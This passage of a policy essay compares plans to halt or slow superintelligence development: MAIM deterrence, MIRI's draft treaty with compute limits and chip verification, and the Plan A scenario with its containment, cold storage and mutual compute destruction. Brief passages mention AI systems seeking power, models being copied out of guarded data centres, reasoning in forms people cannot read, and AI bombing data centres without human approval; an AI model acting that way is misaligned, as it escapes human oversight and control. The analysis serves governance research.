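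Spending money to show goodwill would achieve little. A leader that secretly meant to dominate its rivals would gain even more from avoiding an attack than a peaceful one would, so it would be willing to spend just as much. A penalty that the leader suffers only if it breaks its word would help. To restrain an aggressive leader, the penalty would have to be at least as large as the gain from domination, which could be enormous. Damage to America's reputation would probably not be enough, because a state that powerful would have little need for anyone's good opinion.

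One of their more speculative ideas is to put AI chips in escrow. The United States would keep many of its chips in a country it did not control and use them remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked a rival. (Plan A has a related mechanism, a mutual power to destroy compute under a treaty.) The obvious weakness is that an overwhelmingly powerful United States might take the chips back by force, although it would have to do so while attacking the rival. They admit that Washington is very unlikely to accept anything like this today.

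They also suggest milder steps, such as giving Congress more control over first strikes and instructing American AI systems to respect other countries' sovereignty. A guarantee that the systems could not help attack a rival would be stronger. But developers do not yet know how to make AI reliably refuse to help with an attack, and the rival would have to be sure it had seen every American system.

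Patell and Guest also recognise that a government's intentions may change, either because new people take office or because great power changes the people already there. In 2018, for example, President Trump withdrew the United States from the nuclear deal that the Obama administration had made with Iran. Still, Patell and Guest's proposal includes reassurance about a state's intentions, which MAIM lacks. A state that only threatens its rival's project leaves the rival unsure of its intentions, and the rival may race harder as a result. Since both countries would be threatening each other under MAIM, both would need to offer this reassurance.

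### Whether the threat helps talks

Hendrycks and Khoja think deterrence would lead naturally to verification. Governments will not let foreign inspectors into their data centres without a strong reason, and the fear of sabotage might be one. The same threat could later enforce any agreement the governments reached.

MIRI finds this circular, because a government needs inspections to know when to threaten its rival but is supposed to obtain them by making the threat. To avoid this problem, it would have to threaten something else, which comes close to blackmail. However, a government may know enough to begin without inspections, since satellites can already find large data centres and spies can discover part of what happens inside them. It could first demand access to the sites it knows about, then use what it learns there to ask for more.

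The United States might also refuse to negotiate under threat. Wildeford and Delaney warn that an American president who negotiated because of a Chinese threat would look weak at home, even if the deal was good. Alternatively, they suggest, the United States could hide and fortify its projects and promise massive retaliation for any attack. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than a standoff without agreed red lines. If Washington chose it, China would see less of American AI, and inspections would be harder to negotiate, much as sabotage made them harder in Iran.

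Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are undecided about deterrence but much more confident about cooperation. They accept that a standoff could give researchers time to make AI safer and governments time to negotiate. But they fear it could end in nuclear war, particularly if one side never realised that the other saw its project as a reason to attack. They also worry that states would train their AI systems to defeat a powerful enemy, which might make the systems more likely to seek power themselves.

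Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue for cooperation using a simple game in which each of two countries either races or holds back. Supporters of racing see a prisoner's dilemma. Each country gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race, while a country that races alone gets 4 and leaves the other with 0. Racing is then the better choice whatever the other country does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this overrates racing, because the winner might lose control of its AI or fail to dominate anyone, and because cooperation has benefits of its own. They change the payoffs to 5 each if both hold back, 1 each if both race, and 3 for racing alone. With these payoffs, a country's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

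They warn that only the order of these numbers matters, but the numbers still help show what a threat of sabotage would change. With their final figures, a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that its rival will too. If the threat cuts the value of racing alone from 3 to 1, because the project would probably not survive, that threshold falls to one in five, which makes restraint easier to choose. But if the country finds its rival's saboteurs already inside its networks, it may decide that the rival is racing. If its estimate of the chance that the rival will hold back falls from 40 per cent to 15 per cent, it will race despite the threat. At 40 per cent, it would have held back even without the threat.

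## A draft treaty to halt the development of superintelligence

Governments that rely on threats of sabotage have to guess which AI projects a rival would attack, but a treaty could specify these in advance. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty of 15 articles under which a coalition led by the United States and China would stop the development of superintelligence everywhere. They work at MIRI, and Abecassis also wrote the critique of MAIM. They believe that developers are not on track to make superintelligence safe, and that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction would justify a halt, possibly for decades.

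The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could prove that a half-trained system would have that ability, so the draft presumes that any unauthorised training above the treaty's limits is an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever the developer intended. An accuser would therefore need evidence about the size of a training run, which is easier to get than evidence about a developer's plans. A limit on training size is a much clearer line than the "recursion" that MAIM's supporters propose.

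### What the parties would give up

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| New training above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
| Training between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Training below 10²² FLOP | Allowed without approval |
| More than 16 H100-equivalents in one place or network | Allowed only at declared, monitored sites |

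By mid-2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above the upper limit, including DeepSeek's R1, which used about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. People could keep using these models but could not retrain them much. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system. They would allow exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

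To train a model in the monitored band, a developer would have to show inspectors its code and data and use only techniques on an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve the run in writing, so either government could stop any medium-sized training run in the coalition.

Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule on chips would affect few private individuals. At the speed assumed in the paper, 16 chips would reach 10²² FLOP in a week and 10²⁴ in two years. (This is about two and a half times the speed used earlier, because it allows for less precise arithmetic.) A small unmonitored cluster could so do permitted training, but forbidden training would take it a very long time.

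This would change quickly if training methods kept improving. The paper cites an estimate that the FLOP needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. After two years at that rate, 16 chips could do in 81 days what now takes them two years. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the FLOP needed about sevenfold.

The draft therefore also restricts research on better ways of training general-purpose AI, ways of spreading training across many small sites, and the design and manufacture of better AI chips. It includes more efficient chips partly because they use less electricity, which makes a data centre easier to hide. Researchers could still develop AI for particular applications such as drug discovery.

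### Who decides, and on what evidence

An Executive Council, initially made up of only the United States and China, would run the coalition by consensus. Either member could veto decisions of the Coalition Technical Body, the treaty's inspectorate. In an emergency, the head of the inspectorate could change the treaty's limits for 30 days without waiting for the Council. Taiwan, where most of the world's AI chips are made, could accept inspections without signing, as it already does for its nuclear plants.

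If one party suspected another of cheating, the response could escalate in four steps:

1. The accuser notifies the other party and the Council. The accused must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days.
2. If there is credible information about a forbidden activity, the Council can order a challenge inspection of the suspected site. The host country must let inspectors in within 24 hours, and in the meantime officials may search people and vehicles leaving the site. No country has to accept more than 20 such inspections a year.
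3. If the Council finds a violation, it can order closer monitoring, make the offender give up chips, call for sanctions or recommend the final step.
4. Parties may take "Protective Actions", which include cyberattacks on the project, seizure of its chips and military strikes. Unless there is no time, they must first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council.

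Inspections under the draft would happen far sooner than under the 2015 Iran deal, which allowed 24 days. But Iran could not veto inspections, whereas under this draft the United States or China could veto an inspection of its own territory and then a finding that it had broken the treaty. Both also have a veto in the Security Council. The procedure could work well against any other country if the two agreed.

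Any party with credible evidence may take the fourth step alone, without the Council's permission, and the Council reviews the action afterwards. If the United States became convinced that China was cheating and China blocked an inspection, American leaders would be left with sanctions and sabotage, so enforcement between the two superpowers would look a lot like MAIM.

The treaty would still improve on MAIM in some ways. Resident inspectors would give earlier warning, and the draft covers in much more detail what happens once the target complies. An attacker must publicly state what it is targeting and what would make it stop, and it may not use the attack to seize territory or overthrow a government. Pauly recommends assurances of this kind because they tie the punishment to a single demand. However, the attacker would help decide whether the target had complied, since an American or Chinese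 veto could apparently hold up the coalition's certificate that the threat was over.

The two governments would gather most of the evidence themselves. Each would use its own intelligence agencies to verify compliance, and the inspectorate would have to give both governments everything it learned. Coe and Vaynman's work suggests instead a neutral body that reports only whether a state is complying, but Scher and colleagues doubt that either government would rely on one. They allow lighter inspections at sensitive military sites, though a government might want to hide a forbidden project there.

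### Leaving the treaty

A party could withdraw on 12 months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests. During that year it would have to send its larger chip clusters and its advanced chip-making machines abroad, or make them unusable under supervision. After leaving, it would still face Protective Actions if it tried to build superintelligence.

A country that left the treaty to race toward superintelligence would have little reason to hand over its chips. On the authors' assumptions, 100,000 H100s could complete a training run a thousand times larger than the treaty's limit in about four months, well before the notice period ended. The authors acknowledge that sanctions did not stop North Korea after it left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

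They mention stronger safeguards but leave them out of the draft. The United States and China could install switches in each other's data centres that could permanently disable the chips. They could also move important data centres to third countries, much as Patell and Guest suggested. Destroying the chips and the factories that make them would give the most warning, because a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. The draft omits this so that people can keep using existing AI.

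### Finding the chips

Inspectors cannot check what a chip is doing until they know where it is. The draft treaty would start with the largest clusters, which are the easiest to find and could exceed the limit soonest.

| H100-equivalents in the cluster | Deadline for registering it | Time it would need to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Useful ways to find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Day 1 | Under 3 hours | Satellites, sales records |
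| 10,000 | Day 1 | 1.2 days | Satellites, sales records |
| 1,000 | Day 10 | 12 days | Sales records, interviews, inspections |
| 100 | Day 100 | 117 days | Owners' reports, compensation, inspections |
| 16 | Year 2 | 2 years | Owners' reports, compensation, sting operations |

The deadlines roughly match the time a cluster would need to finish a forbidden training run, except for the very largest clusters. Most AI chips are in a fairly small number of large data centres, so authorities could account for most of the chips within days. Owners of small clusters could keep ownership of their chips but would have to house them at a monitored site and use them remotely. Inspectors could not use sales records to find smuggled chips.

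The timetable contradicts the treaty. It allows two years to find the smallest clusters, but Article V gives each party 120 days to find and consolidate every cluster of more than 16 chips. According to the paper, clusters of fewer than 100 chips may be quite difficult to find. An honest government could easily miss the Article V deadline and breach the treaty, and its rivals would struggle to tell whether it had cheated.

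New chips would be easier to track than existing ones because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print them. Inspectors would follow each AI chip from the factory to a declared data centre. Any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. A broken chip would count as a working one until inspectors had certified its destruction.

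*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) argues that tracking chips is more reliable than searching for secret data centres. If developers learn to spread training efficiently across several small sites, no single building needs to be large enough to attract attention.

### Telling training from ordinary use

The owner of a monitored data centre could still run existing models for customers, so inspectors would need to tell whether the chips were doing this or training a new model. If they could not tell, the chips would have to be switched off.

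One method, suggested by Scher and Thiergart, is to divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones between groups. Chips training a model together have to exchange huge amounts of data, while a chatbot's answers take up very little, so the divided chips could answer questions efficiently but would be poor at training a large model together. This needs only small changes to existing equipment, and inspectors would not have to see any code. It would become less reliable if developers found ways to train with less communication.

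Another method is to account for the chips' time. The operator records what every chip did, and inspectors repeat a sample of the work to check the records. If the records are accurate, the time left unaccounted for should be too short for a forbidden run.

Such a low limit would require nearly complete records of chip use. At the speed assumed in the draft, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 280,000 chip-hours. A data centre with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, so inspectors would have to account for more than 96 per cent of them, or more than 99.6 per cent in a data centre with 100,000 chips. A higher limit would allow more dangerous training but would be far easier to check.

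Repeating a company's work also means handling its secrets. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, describe a way to protect them. The company's data centre first produces a short code from its data and programs. The code reveals nothing about them, but they would no longer match it if anyone changed them later. The company then sends the originals, encrypted, to a neutral data centre that both governments helped to build and guard. Computers there confirm that the originals match the code and run the other government's tests on them. Each government learns the result without seeing the other's secrets. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, this would remove most of the conflict between transparency and security, but the governments would first have to build a data centre that neither could break into.

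### Which methods are ready

| Method | What it can reveal | Readiness in the 2024 and 2025 studies |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors and cameras | Whether declared chips are still in place | Usable now |
| Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence | Almost any violation | Close to usable, but reliability unknown |
| Slow connections between groups of chips | Whether a site could train a large model | Small changes to existing equipment |
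| Monitoring devices outside the chip | Data traffic or power use | Estimates range from several months to much longer |
| A secure processor added to existing chips | What the chip is computing | Under two years to design and test one version |
| New features built into the chip | What the chip is computing, in most detail | Several years before enough new chips are in use |

Harack and colleagues conclude that governments cannot yet verify compliance with rules about what data centres compute, but probably could after five years of serious effort. They expect the quickest progress from devices outside the chip, such as monitors on network cables, which might take only several months to build and install. Both sides could make these devices together in older factories. A new feature inside an advanced chip is harder to trust, because nobody can examine the whole chip without destroying it.

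Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) are more cautious in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. They describe six largely independent layers of verification: one inside the chip, two that use external devices, and three that rely on whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence. They could think of a plausible answer to every technical problem they found, but they expect that a determined state could get around the hardware layers until researchers make much more progress. The two studies are compatible, since a device can take months to build and years to secure against a foreign intelligence agency. Many of these devices did not yet exist in 2025, so the estimates are educated guesses.

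Baker and colleagues studied projects that use thousands of chips for several months, so their findings also do not cover everything in the draft treaty. The treaty forbids a run that 1,000 chips could finish in 12 days and calls for monitoring clusters of 17 chips.

If governments signed the treaty soon, they would depend heavily on people to reveal violations. The draft offers whistleblowers and their families asylum, and cancels any contract that forbids them to speak. The more people a secret project needs, the more likely it is that one of them will talk, but a government can choose loyal staff and keep the project small. Officials from a researcher's own government may also supervise interviews, and few people would expose a state project in front of them.

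Scher and colleagues also assumed that inspectors could mostly ignore what finished models were doing, because the models of August 2025 did not seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence. Newer models are considerably more capable. Under a treaty signed now, inspectors would probably have to check whether developers were using existing models for forbidden research, and Scher and colleagues say it is unclear how difficult that would be.

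### Chips that report and chips that refuse

In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose attaching a secure processor to each AI chip, inside a case that disables the device if somebody tampers with it. The processor could report what the chip had done and leave the response to governments, or it could apply an agreed set of rules and block forbidden work.

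Reporting forbidden work is easier for a government to accept than having chips refuse it, because the government keeps control of its own chips. If the rules are badly written, officials can also judge a suspicious case harmless. But the other side must notice the report, agree on what it means and act before the project finishes. Chips that refused forbidden work would remove this delay. In the earlier sabotage example, they would have stopped even the project that finished before its rival could attack.

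But whoever controlled the rules would have power over much of another country's economy. A government that feared war might disable its rival's data centres first, and a programming error could shut down harmless services. Baker and colleagues therefore recommend caution with verification tools that can also enforce compliance, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement. This protects against abuse but again allows a party to veto enforcement. The draft treaty lets the Executive Council switch chips off remotely, but the Council works by consensus, so it could not do this to the United States or China against their will.

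Both kinds of chip need a processor that rivals can trust. Aarne and Petrie suggest fitting two, one from each side, and locking the device if their outputs disagree. They also suggest that inspectors take apart a random sample of finished devices. If inspectors tested one device in every thousand, their chance of catching at least one compromised device would be about 10 per cent if there were 100 of them, 63 per cent if there were 1,000, and over 99 per cent if there were 5,000. Sampling would therefore protect well against a large secret training run, which needs many chips, but would do little to stop someone stealing a finished model, for which one compromised device might be enough.

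### Policing research

Research is much harder to monitor than chips, but Scher and colleagues are somewhat reassured that few people are critical to it. They estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, and quote the head of an Amazon laboratory who would trust fewer than 150 people to build a frontier model. But about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and millions know the basics.

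Each country would create an agency to stay in touch with former AI researchers and punish forbidden work. The inspectorate could place auditors in high-risk organisations and track where former researchers work. MIRI adds that the coalition should pay for these researchers to move into safer fields. In 1994 governments set up a centre where former Soviet weapons scientists could do peaceful research, partly to keep them from working for countries that wanted nuclear weapons.

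Secrecy also has a precedent. Since 1946 American law has treated information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment somebody thinks of it, even if they have never worked for the government. In 1979 the government tried to stop a publication from revealing how a hydrogen bomb works, then dropped the case before the Supreme Court could decide whether the law violated free speech. A ban on AI research would affect far more people and would probably face the same free speech challenge.

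The best evidence of forbidden research might come from its results. The inspectorate would test models trained in the monitored band, and if newer models were more capable for the same FLOP, somebody was probably improving the training methods. It could then lower the limits, though it would have to monitor even smaller clusters. The authors admit that a few people working on a new approach with ordinary computers might escape notice. The ban would still slow research a great deal, because most researchers want a legal job, funding and the right to publish, but it is much less likely to stop research altogether for decades.

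### Countries that stay outside

A single country that refused to join could undo everyone else's restraint. MIRI expects such countries to attract researchers and sell cheaper AI services, since their companies would not pay for compliance. If one of them seemed close to superintelligence and the parties doubted they could stop it, they might leave the treaty and race to build superintelligence too.

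The coalition would offer member countries access to its monitored data centres, technical help and a contribution towards inspection costs. Countries that stayed out could not buy AI chips or the machines that make them, and their existing chips would gradually wear out. The coalition might also ban their AI services from its markets, and sanctions and visa bans could follow. The treaty would also forbid citizens of member countries to fund, teach or otherwise help prohibited research anywhere, so a researcher who moved abroad to continue such work could face arrest.

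MIRI calls North Korea and Iran good examples of how the world can treat such countries. The examples are not very encouraging, since North Korea now has nuclear weapons and inspectors have lost track of Iran's enriched uranium. MIRI also says that even one escape from this treaty would be too many, whereas the Non-Proliferation Treaty has survived several new nuclear states.

The narrow chip supply chain is a better reason for optimism. A. Q. Khan could equip a nuclear weapons program with parts from ordinary workshops, but no such network could copy TSMC's factories or ASML's machines. If China joined, almost every important supplier would be inside the coalition or closely tied to it. Without China, the coalition would face a rival already building its own supply chain.

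In a reverse proposal, middle powers would use the same suppliers to press the United States and China to accept limits. The Netherlands has ASML, South Korea has two of the three main makers of the memory that AI chips need, and Taiwan has TSMC. Together they could refuse to supply any country that would not join. They could also offer to host neutral data centres and provide inspectors whom both superpowers might accept.

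Refusing to supply the superpowers would be compellence, and the pressure would build slowly. If chips last five years and a country bought them evenly over that time, it would still have four-fifths of them a year after supplies stopped. ASML, TSMC and the Korean firms would lose their largest customers. The United States could retaliate, since foreign chip factories use American technology, and Taiwan and South Korea depend on American military support. A joint refusal would be hard to sustain against Washington. Middle powers would have a better chance of success if they pressed a reluctant superpower when the other already wanted a deal, or if they demanded a real say in how the deal worked. The draft gives them neither a vote on the Council nor a veto over changes to the treaty.

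### The costs, and the risk of war

Scher and colleagues acknowledge the treaty's main drawbacks. People would lose the benefits of more advanced AI, and the United States would give up its lead. Industry and financial markets would suffer. Inspections might expose secrets, and governments could misuse their new powers to monitor researchers and computers. They respond that superintelligence would be a greater threat to freedom, because between one and ten people might control it.

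They consider a shorter halt and the use of AI to solve the safety problem, but think both might fail. A five-year pause might reduce the danger substantially, they say, but could end before anyone knew how to make superintelligence safe. An AI system capable of doing the safety research might itself be too dangerous to trust.

The most serious objection is that enforcement could start a war. The draft justifies Protective Actions by the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, but that article refers to an armed attack, which a training run is not. The parties would promise not to retaliate against a measured strike. It is hard to imagine either China or the United States keeping this promise after the other's missile had destroyed one of its data centres. The treaty would also gather chips at declared sites, which would give each side a list of targets. This is meant as a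 deterrent, but a government that already feared an attack might see it as a reason not to sign.

They answer that racing to superintelligence is more dangerous still. Whether it is depends on the 10 per cent chance of extinction they often mention and on how well the treaty would work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the treaty cut this risk from 10 per cent to 3 and created a 2 per cent risk of nuclear war. A government that believed this should sign. But if it expected so much cheating that the risk of extinction fell only to 9 per cent, it could reasonably refuse, even though it took the danger just as seriously.

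### Getting there in stages

The authors say that governments lacked the political will for such a treaty in 2025. They think leaders would find the will if they understood the danger. They also sketch six stages by which the two superpowers might reach an agreement, but call this one possible path and do not recommend it over others.

In the first stage, the two leaders would promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals, banks or elections. Their governments would also start tracking chips and developing ways to verify limits. In the second, they would set up secure communication channels, confidentially tell each other every year about their most important AI systems and data centres, and give notice of large training runs. In the third, they would negotiate the limits and test the inspections on each other, and in the fourth they would bring the treaty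 into force. The fifth stage would be for research into making superintelligence safe, and nobody would build it until the sixth.

The agreements that the United States and China reached in September and November 2026 resemble parts of the first two stages, but nothing they have published commits either country to disclosing its data centres or announcing a training run.

The hardest step is probably from the second stage to the third, when the governments would have to move from exchanging information to giving things up. A slow approach also gives a state that expects limits more time to hide chips. According to the paper, delay also makes a treaty harder to enforce, because chips spread and training methods improve.

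Governments could begin research on verification before they agree on any limit. If they waited for a crisis to create the political will, they would have inspectors and cameras but few of the devices that take years to develop. They would then have to switch off many chips that better equipment could have let them keep using.

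## Plan A, and how long a pause could hold

MIRI's draft treaty would stop most progress in AI, possibly for decades. Plan A, a proposal from the following year, would let AI improve under joint supervision until it matched the best human experts, then pause it for about five years. *AI 2040* presents the plan as a year-by-year story. It was published by the AI Futures Project, an American nonprofit best known for *AI 2027*, a forecast of an AI race. Vice-President JD Vance read that forecast, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Daniel Kokotajlo and his five co-authors call Plan A a recommendation, not a prediction. In their story, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 without the deal, which delays it to 2040.

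### From a deal in 2029 to a restart in 2040

The United States and China make their deal in 2029, pause frontier development in 2035 and restart it in 2040, according to Gan's summary of the timetable. Commentators date the pause differently because the plan slows AI in several ways. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* describes a temporary halt to all new training early in the plan, while governments negotiate the lasting rules. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* dates the pause from about 2030, when the deal starts to hold back software improvements. But AI systems keep getting more capable until 2035, because developers train them on more and more chips.

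During those years both countries set a ceiling on capabilities and raise it together. Companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek still train the models and sell access to them. The governments stop at the level of top human experts because they expect to be able to contain such systems even if they cannot fully trust them. Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote parts of the scenario, describes the precautions in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Guards would search people for storage devices as they left the data centres, and outside connections would be so slow that copying a model out would take decades. Huge numbers of the expert-level AIs would spend the pause working out how to make superintelligence safe.

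Alexander also explains why the pause should not last much longer. Arms control agreements tend to collapse, and the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons expired in 2026. A hidden project might eventually catch up. Chips and training methods will improve until a university's computers could train a dangerous system. He concludes that the deal must achieve its purpose within a decade or two.

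### Finding the chips and publishing the research

The two governments would take control of the supply of new chips, find the existing ones and move nearly all of them to data centres that both sides audit. The authors estimate that the governments could trace 98.5 per cent of existing chips from the size of data centres and sales records. Alexander says the monitoring equipment would take one or two years to develop, compared with the five years Harack and colleagues thought necessary. *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with Kokotajlo, puts the initial cost of this equipment at under $10 billion. The equipment would add 0.1 to 1 per cent to the cost of each new data centre.

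Plan A would publish research on better training methods, which MIRI would ban. Frontier companies would have to disclose their algorithms, and *Total research transparency would be nice* calls this the plan's main mechanism. A company that could not keep a new method secret would have less reason to rush to find one. Outside experts could also judge whether a planned system was safe. The countries in the deal, called the Consortium, would decide which published methods were too dangerous to use.

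Anyone with hidden chips could also read published research. One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement replied with a proposal to limit advanced AI research to people with security clearance and to station Chinese and American officials in each other's laboratories. Another reader objected that both governments would then learn of any extremely efficient method, and each could use it in secret. One author answered that secrecy would also make it harder for the public to assess the risks.

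### What a covert project could do

Plan A calculates that a covert project would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI faster and faster. In its scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, roughly half of them used for AI research, and the covert project has about 500,000. Forethought puts China's share of the world's compute before the deal at 8 per cent, which would be about 16 million H100-equivalents. If inspectors missed 1.5 per cent of those, China would have 240,000 hidden, about half the number Plan A assumes, so the assumption is suitably cautious.

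At the speed assumed earlier, a covert project with half a million chips would complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about six days and exceed the limit in MIRI's treaty within an hour and a half. Plan A can tolerate such a project because it compares it with the open ones, which would have about 200 times as many chips for research. MIRI's treaty instead sets a fixed limit, which applies however far ahead the open projects are.

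The comparison becomes less reassuring after 2035, when the open projects stop improving and the covert one has five years to catch up, helped by published research. The second half of the pause therefore depends partly on reliable lie detectors, which nobody has invented yet. The authors expect them by 2037. Officials could then prove they were not cheating, and refusing the test would look suspicious. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a broadly favourable review, gives reliable lie detection about a 70 per cent chance of arriving in time.

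### Data centres within the rival's reach

Plan A calls its main means of enforcement mutually assured compute destruction. The United States would put its new data centres in Mongolia, next to China, and China would put its own in Canada. Each country's chips would also need regular coded messages from the other country to keep running. If one government caught the other cheating, it could withhold its messages and destroy the nearby data centres without attacking the other's territory. MIRI mentioned similar safeguards but left them out of its draft.

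Under Plan A, each country would keep a reserve of compute in "cold storage" that its rival could not destroy. The reserve would be about as large as the country's total compute before the deal. If the deal collapsed and both sides carried out their threats, they would return to roughly the computing power of the late 2020s. This gives Plan A an advantage over MAIM, under which a government would have to find and reach its rival's data centres without help.

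In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects that the plan treats Mongolia and Canada as convenient locations instead of countries with interests. Both countries could bargain over security guarantees and access to technology, as could Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands. Mongolia would also have to agree in advance to Chinese strikes on its soil. Friedman adds that making both sides vulnerable does not necessarily make them cautious.

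### Why more chips could make a collapse worse

Tom Davidson, who wrote the essay for the research organisation Forethought, supports slowing AI down but fears that Plan A would make a failed deal much more dangerous, because compute would keep growing while the deal held back software. Using Plan A's own figures, he calculates that the world would have about 100 times as much compute in 2033 as in 2030, and that compute would grow another hundredfold by 2040. By Plan A's estimate, each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. The first hundredfold increase would therefore make it about 25 times as fast, and the two together about 600 times as fast.

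Gan assumes a weaker effect, in which quadrupling research compute only doubles the speed of research. The table shows how long an explosion would take under each assumption if it would have taken a year in 2030.

| When the deal collapses | Compute compared with 2030 | Using the Plan A authors' estimate | Using Gan's assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2033 | 100 times | about two weeks | about five weeks |
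| 2040 | 10,000 times | less than a day | less than four days |

Either way, governments would have very little time to react. A cheat could also use all the published methods the Consortium had forbidden. More companies and countries would have enough chips to start an intelligence explosion, so each would have more rivals to fear and more reason to go first.

How much this matters depends on what would happen without a deal. Davidson says that if an explosion is coming anyway and is 99 per cent likely to cause human extinction, speeding it up can hardly make things worse. But if a shortage of compute would have prevented an explosion, and the risk of extinction was only 10 per cent, Plan A could create a danger that would not otherwise exist.

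*Plan A by AI 2040* replies that speed may not be the main source of risk. The danger also depends on how much developers know about controlling AI when the explosion begins, and they would have been learning throughout the deal. They might also choose to go more slowly than their chips allowed. This is a good reply for a collapse in 2039, after years of safety research by expert-level AIs, but a weaker one for a collapse in 2033, when there would already be 100 times as much compute but the long pause for safety research would not have started.

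### Whether the victim would destroy the chips

Destroying the new data centres would remove most of the extra compute, but Forethought doubts both that governments could do it and that they would. Inspectors might need days to confirm a violation, and by then the explosion could be over. A government that cheated could also copy its models to a safe place, disable the switches in its chips and send troops to defend its data centres. If Europe caught up and put some data centres within American reach and others within China's, neither country alone could destroy all of Europe's compute.

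Davidson worries most that a government might not carry out its threat to destroy a cheater's data centres. If China catches the United States cheating, it can destroy the American data centres and lose its own in return, or it can keep its own and race. Nuclear deterrence works because fear of retaliation stops a government from attacking, but here the same fear would stop it from enforcing the deal. China would also have to destroy American chip factories and robot-run industry, or the United States could soon rebuild. The plan puts the factories and industry in special zones that the rival can reach, so carrying out the threat in full would destroy most of both countries' physical economies.

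China would have another reason to hold back. In the scenario, the United States has 35 per cent of the world's compute in 2040 and China has 20 per cent. Of the compute in cold storage, the United States has 80 per cent and China has 8 per cent. Destroying everything else would increase the American advantage from less than 2:1 to 10:1. The United States would benefit from the same shift if it caught China cheating, which makes its threat more believable than China's. China could ask for a larger share of the cold storage, but the United States would then have less protection if the deal failed.

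Davidson suggests programming very reliable AI systems to bomb the data centres without human approval. This would make the threat much more believable, because nobody could lose their nerve. But a false alarm could then destroy both economies.

### Growing through software instead

Davidson leans towards the opposite plan, in which governments stop building chips and chip factories and let AI improve slowly through better software. If the agreement collapsed, the danger would be smaller because there would be no huge stock of chips to use. Governments could also change their minds more easily, because they could add chips later if software proved too risky, but would struggle to persuade anyone to destroy expensive data centres.

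Davidson admits this plan has serious drawbacks. Developers can use extra chips to run large models that reason in ordinary language, which people can check, while more efficient models might reason in a form people cannot read. Software also leaks to covert projects much more easily than hardware. A covert project with 100,000 chips would matter less in Plan A, where everyone else has vastly more, than in a world that had stopped making chips. Davidson is not sure which plan is safer, and says the AI Futures Project does not seem sure either.

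At least one contributor to the scenario also prefers tight limits on the chip supply. In a reply to the AI Futures Project's announcement, this contributor guessed that such limits alone could often gain 15 to 30 years, even if research on algorithms continued.

### What each side gains

Plan A gives China a strong incentive to join if it is losing the race. China's share of the world's compute would rise from 8 to 20 per cent by 2040, and it could read American research. Together these are a much larger concession than selling China older Nvidia chips. In return the United States would get limits on Chinese AI and inspectors to check compliance, but would give up most of its lead. Davidson fears that if the deal failed, China could use its industrial strength to win the race.

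China may not think it needs the deal. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical essay, puts the American lead in AI models at perhaps eight months and notes that China leads in batteries, industrial robots, electricity and much else. China's leaders may doubt that a lead of a few months in AI could let the United States dominate them. One of the scenario's authors conceded that this would weaken China's motive for a deal. He added that if China did catch up, the United States would have more reason to want one, because the side that is falling behind usually has more to gain from a deal.

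### Settling disputes before the last resort

The essay mainly criticizes Plan A for having no procedure for settling disagreements. In the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on AI that keeps learning after its release. American regulators think this is dangerous because they can no longer test everything a system will be able to do, but Chinese regulators disagree. The American president calls Xi, and they "bargain and threaten" until Xi agrees to a ban that applies to both countries. In general, the Consortium bans whatever most countries consider unsafe, with powerful countries counting for more.

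Agreements are usually supposed to replace this kind of bargaining with rules. The essay cites the World Trade Organization, which has a procedure for settling trade disputes. A government about to put its data centres within a rival's reach would want to know what steps would come before anyone destroyed them.

The author replied that his team had debated how much structure to include. He invited the critic to suggest something better, and argued that public research and the mutual threat would improve on today's race even if governments had to handle each dispute as it arose. The critic answered that the missing procedure could keep governments from signing. China might destroy everyone's chips for an unrelated reason, such as its own economy depending less on them, and an unstable American president might do the same. Radar can detect incoming missiles, but whether an AI project was dangerous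 would have to be decided by a panel of experts, who often disagree.

The author is right that an imperfect deal can be better than none, but his answer does not address the risk that a dispute will escalate. An agreed procedure for disputes would not force either superpower to accept a ruling, as the vetoes in MIRI's draft show. But it could give them steps to take between an angry telephone call and the destruction of both countries' data centres, such as temporarily halting the disputed work while experts from both sides tested it.

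### The price of deterrence

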